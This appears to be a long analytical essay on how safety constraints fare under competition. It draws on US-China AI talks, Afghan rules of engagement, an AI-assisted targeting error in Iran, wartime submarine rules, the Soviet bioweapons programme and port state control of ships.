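A rival is most likely to adopt a safety method without encouragement if the method improves performance. A method that only adds a burden, such as making an AI agent wait for a person to approve each step, is much safer to share because it gives the rival almost no new capability. But sharing the method doesn't shorten the wait, and the rival will accept the delay only if it fears losing control of its own systems, as the Soviet leadership had reason to fear a rogue officer. A rival that thinks the danger is remote, or expects others to suffer most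 of the harm, could understand the method and still not use it.

The donor also couldn't easily check whether its rival was using the device. Even the American defense secretary who had ordered the Minuteman locks didn't know that their codes were set to eight zeros. A foreign government would find it even harder to learn whether a Chinese or American laboratory had switched its safeguards on.

Hidden switches are a problem here too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied building any. Chinese engineers would have similar doubts about safety software they couldn't inspect. They could implement an openly published method themselves, which avoids most of this suspicion.

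RAND therefore recommends starting with less technical subjects. The two countries could discuss how to manage risk, which dangerous abilities should trigger extra precautions, and how companies report accidents. China could offer lessons on reporting, because all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND also values early meetings for the relationships they create, which is consistent with Ding's findings.

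### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Biden administration held talks with China about AI in Geneva in 2024, and the two countries discussed it again under President Trump at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the delegations there discussed keeping the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors". Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, and past nuclear cooperation also tended to work better against theft than against the dangers the great powers posed to each other. In the interview where he announced the protocol, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead.

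In September Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In the official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the US calls this the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China calls it the AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about machines far more capable than people.

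The incident channel fits RAND's advice well, since a warning need not reveal how to build a better model. But the channel lets one government tell the other that something has already gone wrong, so it is not a safety device, such as a lock that prevents an unauthorized launch. A warning could still stop an accident from turning into a war if the other side believes it.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10, ahead of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments can exchange testing methods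 without promising to delay a model that fails a test, and such a delay would cause most of the competitive loss.

The first talks this year took place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can arrange a hotline, but if Ding is right, passing on complex safety methods would require engineers who know each other's work. Many of those engineers work for companies that compete directly, which was not true of the nuclear laboratories.

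Governments can also let such relationships lapse. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their official cooperation on the subject has since broken down. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials that month defended the renewed AI talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support in Washington for the talks, but it also gives Chinese engineers a reason to say less.

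## Do restrictive rules of engagement cost armies their wars?

Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how soldiers may use force, make a difference every time a patrol comes under fire, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon makes no difference on most days because nobody is trying to fire the weapon. The rules also restrict only one side. In Afghanistan, the Taliban ignored the coalition's rules and suffered little for it, which makes the war a hard test of whether an army can restrain itself without losing to a rival that doesn't.

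### Orders stricter than the law

The law of armed conflict sets the minimum restrictions on how armies fight. Soldiers may attack only combatants and military objectives, and they must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may launch an attack that they expect to kill or otherwise harm civilians only if that harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Governments and commanders set rules of engagement to serve political and military aims as well as to meet legal duties. The rules can forbid attacks that the law would allow, for instance to influence world opinion or keep a conflict from escalating, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers. American rules always leave a unit's commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against an attack or an imminent threat. Once a senior authority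 has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may also attack its members on sight, unless those members are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Lower-level commanders can add restrictions as long as they notify the secretary of defense, a provision that later caused trouble in Afghanistan.

### McChrystal's directive

By the spring of 2009, the war was going badly for the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that attacks on Afghan government infrastructure in the first five months of the year were 156 percent higher than in the same months of 2008. International forces had reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, or 39 percent of civilian deaths in the war that year. In May 2009, air strikes during a battle in Farah province killed many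 more civilians.

General Stanley McChrystal took command that June. He had spent years commanding the special operations units that hunted terrorist leaders in Iraq, so he was not generally averse to force. On July 2 he issued a directive that allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under very limited conditions, which remain secret. It left searches of Afghan homes to Afghan forces, and it let soldiers defend themselves if they had no other way to counter a threat. According to an official account, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), troops could break contact and wait instead of calling for aircraft if Taliban fighters took cover in a family's house.

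McChrystal defended the directive mainly on military grounds. In the released text, which appears in the Red Cross case study *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, he accepted that restraint "entails risks to our troops" but argued that alienating the population would create far greater ones. An air strike might save a platoon, but if it also killed a family, their relatives might join the Taliban and their neighbours might stop warning soldiers about roadside bombs, so more soldiers would die later. In terms of the earlier test, *c* was the extra danger in each fight and *g* was the reduction in future attacks.

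The best-known example of restraint helping troops involves a Marine battalion in Helmand province. In January 2010 a crowd pelted the Marines with rocks and bricks, believing that Americans had defaced a Koran, and several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules allowed them to use force, but they held their fire until word spread that the Taliban had planted the rumour. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding bombs, largely because local people told it where they were. The Marines' restraint may have encouraged those tips, but a battalion already on good terms with local people might have received them anyway.

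### Counting the attacks that followed

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested the reasoning with the coalition's own records. Joseph Felter also led the coalition team that explained the commander's intentions to troops in the field, so he was not a neutral outsider. The records covered January 2009 to March 2010 and listed 4,077 civilians killed or wounded and 24,937 combat incidents. Insurgents caused more than 86 percent of the civilian casualties.

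Heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore divided the period into two-week blocks and grouped districts with similar recent violence, a similar ethnic make-up and the same time of year. Within a group, whether coalition fire hit civilians in a given block should have been largely luck. Attacks before the casualties showed no relation to how many civilians the coalition went on to harm, which supports that assumption.

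After a typical coalition-caused incident, which killed or wounded two civilians, an average district of 83,000 people had one extra violent incident over the next six weeks. The effect peaked 14 weeks after the casualties, and violence stayed higher for about six months. Casualties caused by insurgents had no significant effect on violence, so the Taliban do not seem to have been penalized for harming civilians as the coalition was.

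Condra and colleagues concluded from the timing and location of the attacks that bereaved relatives and neighbours were joining the insurgency. Attacks rose slowly after the deaths, in the district where they occurred, and almost entirely in areas dominated by Pashtuns, whose social code attaches great importance to avenging a wrong. If people had merely stopped giving the coalition information, attacks should have risen at once, and if the Taliban had used the deaths as propaganda, attacks should have risen in other districts too.

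The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The first version of the study, which Condra and colleagues released in July 2010, gave six extra incidents instead of one, and TIME's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* (2010) publicized that figure before the October revision. Even the revised figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's underlying rate of 0.03 extra attacks per 1,000 people for each casualty per 1,000 people, which works out at 0.06 attacks for two casualties.

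The coalition caused at most 14 percent of the casualties, or about 570, which is equivalent to 285 typical incidents. If each incident led to one extra attack, as estimated, restraint could have prevented roughly 1 percent of all the combat recorded. The true share would be larger because the effect lasted longer than six weeks, but the estimate gives no reason to think restraint could have removed most of the violence. The study supports McChrystal's belief that killing civilians created enemies, but it did not measure how many soldiers died because they held back, so it leaves open whether *g* was larger than *c*.

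### The different result in Iraq

The same method showed no lasting effect in Iraq. But Felter and Shapiro wrote in 2017 that a typical coalition-caused incident there led to about two more attacks in the average district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the following week.

Both results can be true because they measure changes over different periods. The 2010 study used six-week averages to look for changes in the longer trend, while the later figures come from a week-by-week analysis of Iraq. Suppose attacks in a district rise from the usual 10 a week to 11 for two weeks, then return to 10. The six-week average rises only to 10.3, an increase easily lost among ordinary fluctuations.

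One would expect a brief rise if angry Iraqis stopped passing on information for a week or two. In crowded Iraqi cities full of coalition troops, insurgents depended on their neighbours' silence. Rural Afghanistan had fewer soldiers and witnesses, so the Taliban depended less on silence and more on recruits, who take time to find and train. Condra and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. It is plausible, but two wars are too few to test it.

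### What happened to civilians

Coalition troops did change their behaviour. They killed or wounded about one civilian for every 25 combat incidents before the directive, and about one for every 50 afterwards. The decline began in late May 2009, when commanders started to stress civilian casualties, so the written order can't account for all of it. In the year after the directive, civilian casualties caused by coalition and Afghan government forces fell by 28 percent.

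Total civilian deaths nevertheless rose sharply. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed, because the limits also protected Taliban fighters, who caused most of the deaths. More fighting could also explain much of the rise. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per combat incident throughout the period, so the combined rate for both sides fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. A 12 percent increase in combat would have offset that decline, and combat increased throughout the summer of 2009.

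### The soldiers' case

Many of the soldiers who carried out the directive thought it was getting people killed. An Army Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon fired grenades, machine guns and recoilless rifles, but the walls were too thick. It asked an attack helicopter to fire a missile, but superiors refused and ordered the platoon back to base. The officer found such missions the hardest to explain to soldiers who were risking their lives.

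The men who had shot the Ranger presumably survived to fight again, which was the main objection to waiting out an enemy in a house. Taliban fighters often chose positions among civilians, and a rule against bombing homes made those positions safer for the fighters. Afghan government troops, who relied heavily on American firepower, were also unhappy when coalition units declined to use it.

Amore (2013), in *Rules of Engagement*, argues that the rules and a misapplication of the law contributed to American deaths at Ganjgal, where insurgents ambushed a group of American trainers and Afghan troops in September 2009. The Americans repeatedly asked for artillery and air support that did not come in time. Military investigators put much of the blame on the inadequate response of officers at a nearby headquarters. The two explanations overlap, since an officer who is unsure what the rules permit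 may find it safer to refuse.

Restraint also did not always earn the goodwill meant to justify it. During a raid in Ghazni province in 2010, Rangers returned fire, and some of their bullets passed through a fighter and hit a woman behind him. The Rangers' own inquiry supported their account, but an Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that nobody had provoked them and that no Taliban had been there. If people believed the Afghan inquiry, the Rangers' care earned the coalition no goodwill.

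In the spring of 2010, one American officer complained of "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory". The complaint is reasonable even if McChrystal was right about the wider war. A platoon that holds its fire takes the risk immediately, while attacks decline over several months across a whole district, which may mostly benefit the unit that replaces it. Like Schelling's hockey players, soldiers would be slow to accept such a risk unless somebody imposed it on all of them. McChrystal found that troops who had lived among Afghans for a long time were the quickest to understand the value of restraint.

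### Petraeus's revision

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, after a magazine article quoted McChrystal's staff disparaging American political leaders. Petraeus had promised the Senate to look into the soldiers' complaints. He concluded that the directive was generally sound, but that some lower-level commanders had added restrictions. They had reason to, because an officer who approved a strike that killed a family could expect an inquiry. One Ranger commander admitted that fear of getting the task force shut down was a major reason for complying.

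The new directive, published in part in CENTCOM's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), barred subordinate commanders from restricting force further without Petraeus's approval. It stated that protecting troops in trouble was as much a "moral imperative" as protecting Afghan civilians. Otherwise it kept most of McChrystal's approach. Before a strike, the commander approving it had to determine that no civilians were present, with two secret exceptions concerning danger to coalition and Afghan forces. A retired Air Force general told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that there was "very little difference" between the two directives.

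Petraeus and the former Army officer Christopher Kolenda later wrote that between 2010 and 2012, civilian casualties caused by the coalition fell by 41 percent while American losses in ground combat fell by 22 percent. Petraeus was defending his own record, and the coalition had also sent many more troops, so the figures don't prove that restraint saved soldiers. But they are evidence against the claim that an army can protect civilians only by losing more of its own people, and they suggest that part of *c* came from how officers applied the constraint, much as the FDA's slowness in the 1960s came partly from its own staff.

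### After the Taliban won

In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul, and the government that the coalition had supported for almost twenty years collapsed. Restraint did not win the war, but that doesn't mean it caused the defeat. The war was going badly before McChrystal arrived, and the coalition made some of its clearest gains, in Helmand and Kandahar, while his and Petraeus's rules applied. The United States relaxed its rules on air strikes in 2017 and dropped more bombs on Afghanistan in 2019 than in any other year of that decade, but did not defeat the Taliban. The Soviet army used force far less discriminately in the 1980s and also left without winning.

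Felter and Shapiro argue that foreign troops can persuade people not to hate them, but however carefully they behave, they won't win much support for the local government they are fighting for if people regard it as corrupt or illegitimate. The coalition's defeat is therefore good evidence that restraint was not enough to win. It is much weaker evidence about whether looser rules would have hastened or delayed the defeat, since nobody can rerun the war.

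### Wars between states

McChrystal's reasoning holds only where the local population's help decides the outcome. In a counterinsurgency, soldiers often need local people to tell them who the enemy is. In an ordinary war between states, the enemy wears a uniform and the stronger army can win without the population's help. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), Felter said that civilian deaths during the 2003 advance on Baghdad were tragic but would not have stopped the army from toppling Saddam Hussein. Felter said such deaths began to obstruct the mission once it became rebuilding the country.

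Chris De Cock, a law professor and retired colonel, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024). He objects to rules that borrow policing standards, under which soldiers may use only the minimum force needed to meet a threat. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is not threatening anyone at that moment. A soldier trained on both standards may hesitate, which in a large war could lead to deaths and even the failure of the mission. De Cock would keep the legal protections for civilians but remove most of the additional restraint.

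A state fighting another state can still gain from additional restraint if it relies on allies who might withdraw their support, or if it expects to govern the territory it captures. It may also hope that the enemy will show restraint in return. But these gains are less dependable than tips about roadside bombs, and the pressure to win is greater, which led navies to abandon limits on submarine warfare in both world wars. Competition between states resembles Dai's scenario more closely than counterinsurgency does, so Afghanistan offers limited reassurance.

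### American policy since 2022

In 2022 the Pentagon started the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which was supposed to make commanders plan attacks more thoroughly, for example by mapping in real time where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, after defense secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a priority. According to current and former national security staff, the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

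Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). In 1962, by contrast, generals had resisted a constraint that civilian leaders wanted. Members of Congress argued that the cuts endangered American troops and might break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The argument about troops is close to McChrystal's.

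*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records on civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. The Pentagon has acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes its air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (*U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, CBS News, 2026). Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm, though the total alone can't show by how much. In September 2026 a group of Western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians, but the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent nobody (*US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, Allam and Rose,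 2026).

The Pentagon dropped the programme because a new defense secretary had different priorities, not because a rival had beaten it on the battlefield. No outside authority could penalize the change as the FAA can penalize Boeing. An army's restraint beyond what the law requires can therefore disappear even while many of its officers think it is worthwhile. It can also return. Rose and Allam reported in August that public anger over civilian deaths might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

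### The school in Minab

Much of that anger concerned a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a preliminary American investigation indicated within two weeks that the United States had fired the missiles, probably because of an error on its target list. Outdated intelligence had identified the site as an Iranian naval base.

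Officials and journalists disagree about how far AI was responsible for the deadly school strike in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* traces the mistake to people working from old information. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer who did not compare them with earlier pictures had little reason to doubt the target.

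In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Petraeus, now retired, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

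Both sides could be right. Maven lets planners do hours or days of work in minutes, and a person who approves its recommendation after reading the same outdated record is not an independent check on it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but the military's poorly connected databases did not bring the note to the people choosing targets. That note could have prevented the strike. In a 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should be removed. The error therefore predated the staffing cuts, although a larger civilian-protection staff might have caught it.

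Checking the target against a recent map would have required much less sacrifice than McChrystal asked of the Rangers, because no soldier had to stay under fire during the check. If each check takes ten minutes and a campaign opens with 1,000 targets, the work takes about 167 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in a little over eight hours before the war begins. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. Central Command evidently considers more checking practical.

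The case concerns the legal minimum as well as additional restraint, because the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An American general from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent (2026). An official told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late October, so outsiders could not tell how carefully anyone had checked Maven's recommendation or whether the campaign's pace had left time to do so.

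## Which constraints were evaded or dropped under competition?

When the Second World War began, all the major naval powers had agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. Germany abandoned the rule within months, and the United States did so on the day it entered the war. A review of safety constraints should include those that collapsed or nearly did, as well as those that lasted, such as aircraft certification and drug trials.

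### Submarines and merchant crews

Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship, but could sink it only after putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. A 1930 treaty applied this to submarines. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States confirmed it in the London Protocol of November 1936, and Germany and many other states soon joined. According to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land or another ship made the people in them safe in the weather at the time. A submarine could skip these steps only if the merchant ship refused to stop or resisted a search.

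A submarine's main protection was staying hidden. To obey the rule, it had to surface, order the ship to stop and wait while the crew got to safety, and it had no room to take them aboard. According to a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article, the average submarine was also too slow and too lightly armed to make escape very risky for many merchant ships. A merchant ship with one gun could cripple a surfaced submarine, and a ship with a radio could call for help.

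The British Admiralty armed its merchant ships, told them to report any submarine they saw, and announced on October 1, 1939 that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, blames the rule's failure partly on the treaties' drafters, who protected merchant ships without forbidding them to carry guns. A submarine commander who could not rescue a crew could lawfully only let the ship go. A navy that followed the rule therefore either gave up targets or risked losing submarines.

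Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, told the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg that Germany had begun the war with instructions taken almost literally from the Protocol. The prosecution argued that Germany had ignored the Protocol from the first day. In either case, the orders soon became looser. Dönitz let U-boats attack ships that sailed in convoy or used their radios on sighting a submarine. From September 21, 1939, U-boats could also attack any ship sailing without lights in the English Channel, and from October 17 they could attack all enemy merchant ships. By mid-January 1940, they could sink even neutral ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine had done it.

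Those January orders exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign had brought the United States into the First World War, and sinking American ships again could have brought it into this one. Greece posed no comparable threat, and Germany had already told its U-boats to attack Greek ships around Britain. Germany seems to have kept to the rule longest where breaking it might create a powerful new enemy.

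The United States had condemned unrestricted submarine warfare for decades. But HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, recounts that Admiral Harold Stark ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on December 7, 1941. Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of attacking Pearl Harbor. Holwitt thinks policymakers in Washington probably did not know this, and he finds that the Navy had planned to drop the rule against such warfare whatever Japan did. Naval officers made the decision almost entirely without the civilian government.

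The United States had a strong military reason to drop its limits on submarine attacks, because Japan could not fight without imported oil and other supplies. Before the war, American doctrine allowed submarines to make surprise attacks on convoys, troopships and clearly armed merchant ships. It forbade them from even trying to stop a merchant ship sailing alone, in case the ship had hidden guns. Japan did not organize convoys systematically until March 1944, so most of its merchant ships would have been safe from submarines under these rules.

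Instead, American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, or about 4.8 million tons. Japan had started the war with 6.3 million. The submarine force made up 1.6 percent of the Navy's personnel and accounted for 55 percent of the Japanese ships sunk in the war. By early 1945, almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan. Holwitt believes a Navy bound by the rule might have faced a far longer war. The blockade also killed a very large number of people ashore by starving Japanese soldiers and civilians.

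Germany gained much less from breaking the rule. American shipyards replaced the ships that U-boats sank, Allied escorts and aircraft grew more effective, and three-quarters of the U-boat sailors died. How much a country gained by ignoring the constraint depended on whether its enemy could replace the ships it lost.

Everyone could detect these breaches, since ships disappeared and survivors could say what had happened, but nobody was punished for them. The judges at Nuremberg found that Dönitz had violated the Protocol but did not base any of his sentence on that finding, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told them that the United States had fought the same way from its first day in the war.

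The US Navy also gave up more restraint than it needed to. A narrower rule that protected fishermen and shipwrecked men would have hindered it very little, but its leaders set no new limits in place of the old rule. After sinking three fishing boats in three days, a submarine captain named Slade Cutter asked the admiral in charge what to do about such boats, and the admiral told him to follow his conscience. Cutter stopped, reasoning that a few fish made no difference to Japan's war effort. Other captains kept attacking them. In January 1943 the crew of the *Wahoo* fired on the survivors of a sunken transport. Their captain took them for Japanese troops, but many were Indian prisoners of war.

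*Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists the Protocol as in force with 53 parties. Anyone who judged constraints by counting the treaties still in force would record this one as a success.

### A secret biological weapons programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, with on-site inspections and a ban on research. President Richard Nixon endorsed the idea that November, when he ended the American biological weapons programme. Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the inspections when they negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed in April 1972. Without inspectors, a state could cheat as long as it kept its own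 people quiet. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian medicines. Scientists tried to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more resistant to antibiotics. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing weapons if war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year.

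Obeying the treaty would not obviously have harmed the Soviet Union much. The Americans had concluded that biological weapons had little military use, and some Soviet officers thought their country didn't need them, given its growing nuclear arsenal. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) offers several reasons why the doubters lost. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists knew that the best way to get money for genetic engineering was to promise new weapons. A general who had run the old programme for years wanted a larger one. The military also tended to copy any new technology it thought the Americans had.

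Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were still making biological weapons too. The KGB told scientists so in compulsory briefings. In 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent until 1971 to tell Soviet intelligence that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Soviet documents that researchers later obtained do not show whether this deception influenced the decision to expand the Soviet programme.

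The Soviet Union cheated partly to keep up with the United States, which had already ended its own program. The United States had destroyed its weapons in front of the press, but without inspections it could not easily prove that it had no others. The lack of inspections also made cheating easier.

An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the programme's full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly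 denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted it in 1992.

The cheating brought little visible military advantage. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems, sprayers and small bombs for aircraft, could not reach the United States except for Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. Europe was within range, and Zilinskas notes that NATO countries were poorly prepared. Former Soviet scientists thought the generals might have used the weapons against European ports and airfields, the survivors of a nuclear war, or China's large population, but none of them had clearance to see the plans. Because the arsenal was secret, it could not deter an attack. The Soviet Union spent heavily on it for two decades, though it would have helped only in a major war, which Soviet nuclear weapons already made very unlikely.

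The United States therefore seems to have suffered no competitive loss from obeying a treaty that its main rival was breaking, though it might have if the two had fought in Europe. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention still has no independent inspection body.

### From the flag to the port

The country whose flag a merchant ship flies normally regulates it and certifies that it is safe, but the owner can choose the country. In the 1920s some American owners moved their ships to Panama's register, and in 1948 Liberia opened one designed to attract foreign owners. These "flags of convenience" offered low taxes, freedom to hire cheaper crews and, in many cases, little supervision. Owners who stayed under a strict flag had to compete for the same cargoes with higher costs. By the late 1960s Liberia had the largest registered merchant fleet in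 the world.

Some of the stricter countries responded by relaxing their own rules. In 1987, for example, Norway opened a second register that let owners hire foreign sailors at foreign wages. Competition could have weakened safety standards too. International treaties set minimum standards for hulls, lifeboats and crews, but they relied on each flag state to enforce them, and a state that depended on registration fees had little reason to drive shipowners away by being strict.

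In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of oil. France had no say in how Liberia supervised its ships, but it did control its own ports. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum on port state control, and each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors examine a ship's certificates, equipment and crew, and can detain the ship until its owner fixes any serious danger they find. They apply the main treaty standards even to ships from countries that never ratified the treaties, so an owner can't avoid those standards by registering a ship in such a country.

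The Paris authorities detained about 1,700 ships in 2001, after roughly 9 percent of their inspections. In 2005 they carried out more inspections but detained just under 1,000 ships, a rate of less than 5 percent. In 2023 the rate was a little under 4 percent, from some 17,000 inspections. The fall suggests that owners took better care of their ships, but some of the worst ships may have moved to other regions. Inspectors also concentrate on ships they consider risky, so the rates don't describe the average ship.

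Detention is a good penalty because it cancels what the owner saved. In an invented example, an owner saves $400,000 by neglecting repairs. If inspectors detain the ship, the owner has to pay for the repairs and loses five days' earnings at $20,000 a day, ending up $100,000 worse off than a careful rival. Neglect still saves money on average unless the chance of detention is above 80 percent. A ship that visits four countries in a year, each of which inspects a quarter of its visitors at random, has only a 68 percent chance of being inspected, let alone detained.

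The Paris authorities therefore added other penalties. They publish the names of detained ships, where cargo owners and insurers can see them, and they can ban a ship after repeated detentions. They also sort flags into white, grey and black lists, and inspect ships under low-ranked flags more often. This gave the registers a reason to supervise their customers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have spent years on the white list while still competing on taxes and fees.

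The treaty standards barely changed, but where they had applied to ships according to their flag, they now applied to every ship that used the port. Meeting them became a condition of market access, as meeting the FDA's requirements is for foreign drug companies. European shipowners still face rivals that pay lower taxes and wages, but those rivals can no longer save as much by running dangerous ships into the same harbours.

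A shipowner who doesn't need those harbours can still avoid the rule. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to Asia in defiance of Western sanctions, some under false flags. Many pass close to European coasts without stopping at western European ports, where inspectors could detain them. Europe therefore bears the risk of a spill but has lost its best means of preventing one.

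### Technologies that people left alone

We can't tell how often constraints fail from three that ran into trouble. The research group AI Impacts has looked for a wider range of cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then pick a promising one to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the results for the three they have investigated.

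| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, mainly by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for Covid-19 |

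Geoengineering looks like the most impressive case of restraint, since spraying to cool the climate would cost only $1–10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) explains that opponents stopped it at an early stage. A taboo discouraged scientists from even publishing on the subject until 2006, when the editor of a climate journal broke it. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But two attempts at outdoor experiments did not go ahead, and governments don't want to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. This restraint may be only a delay, because in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

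The trillions in the table are also a poor guide to how tempted anyone was. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, or between a thousandth and a hundredth of the benefit to the world. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) regards uncertainty about who could capture the value as the main reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation.

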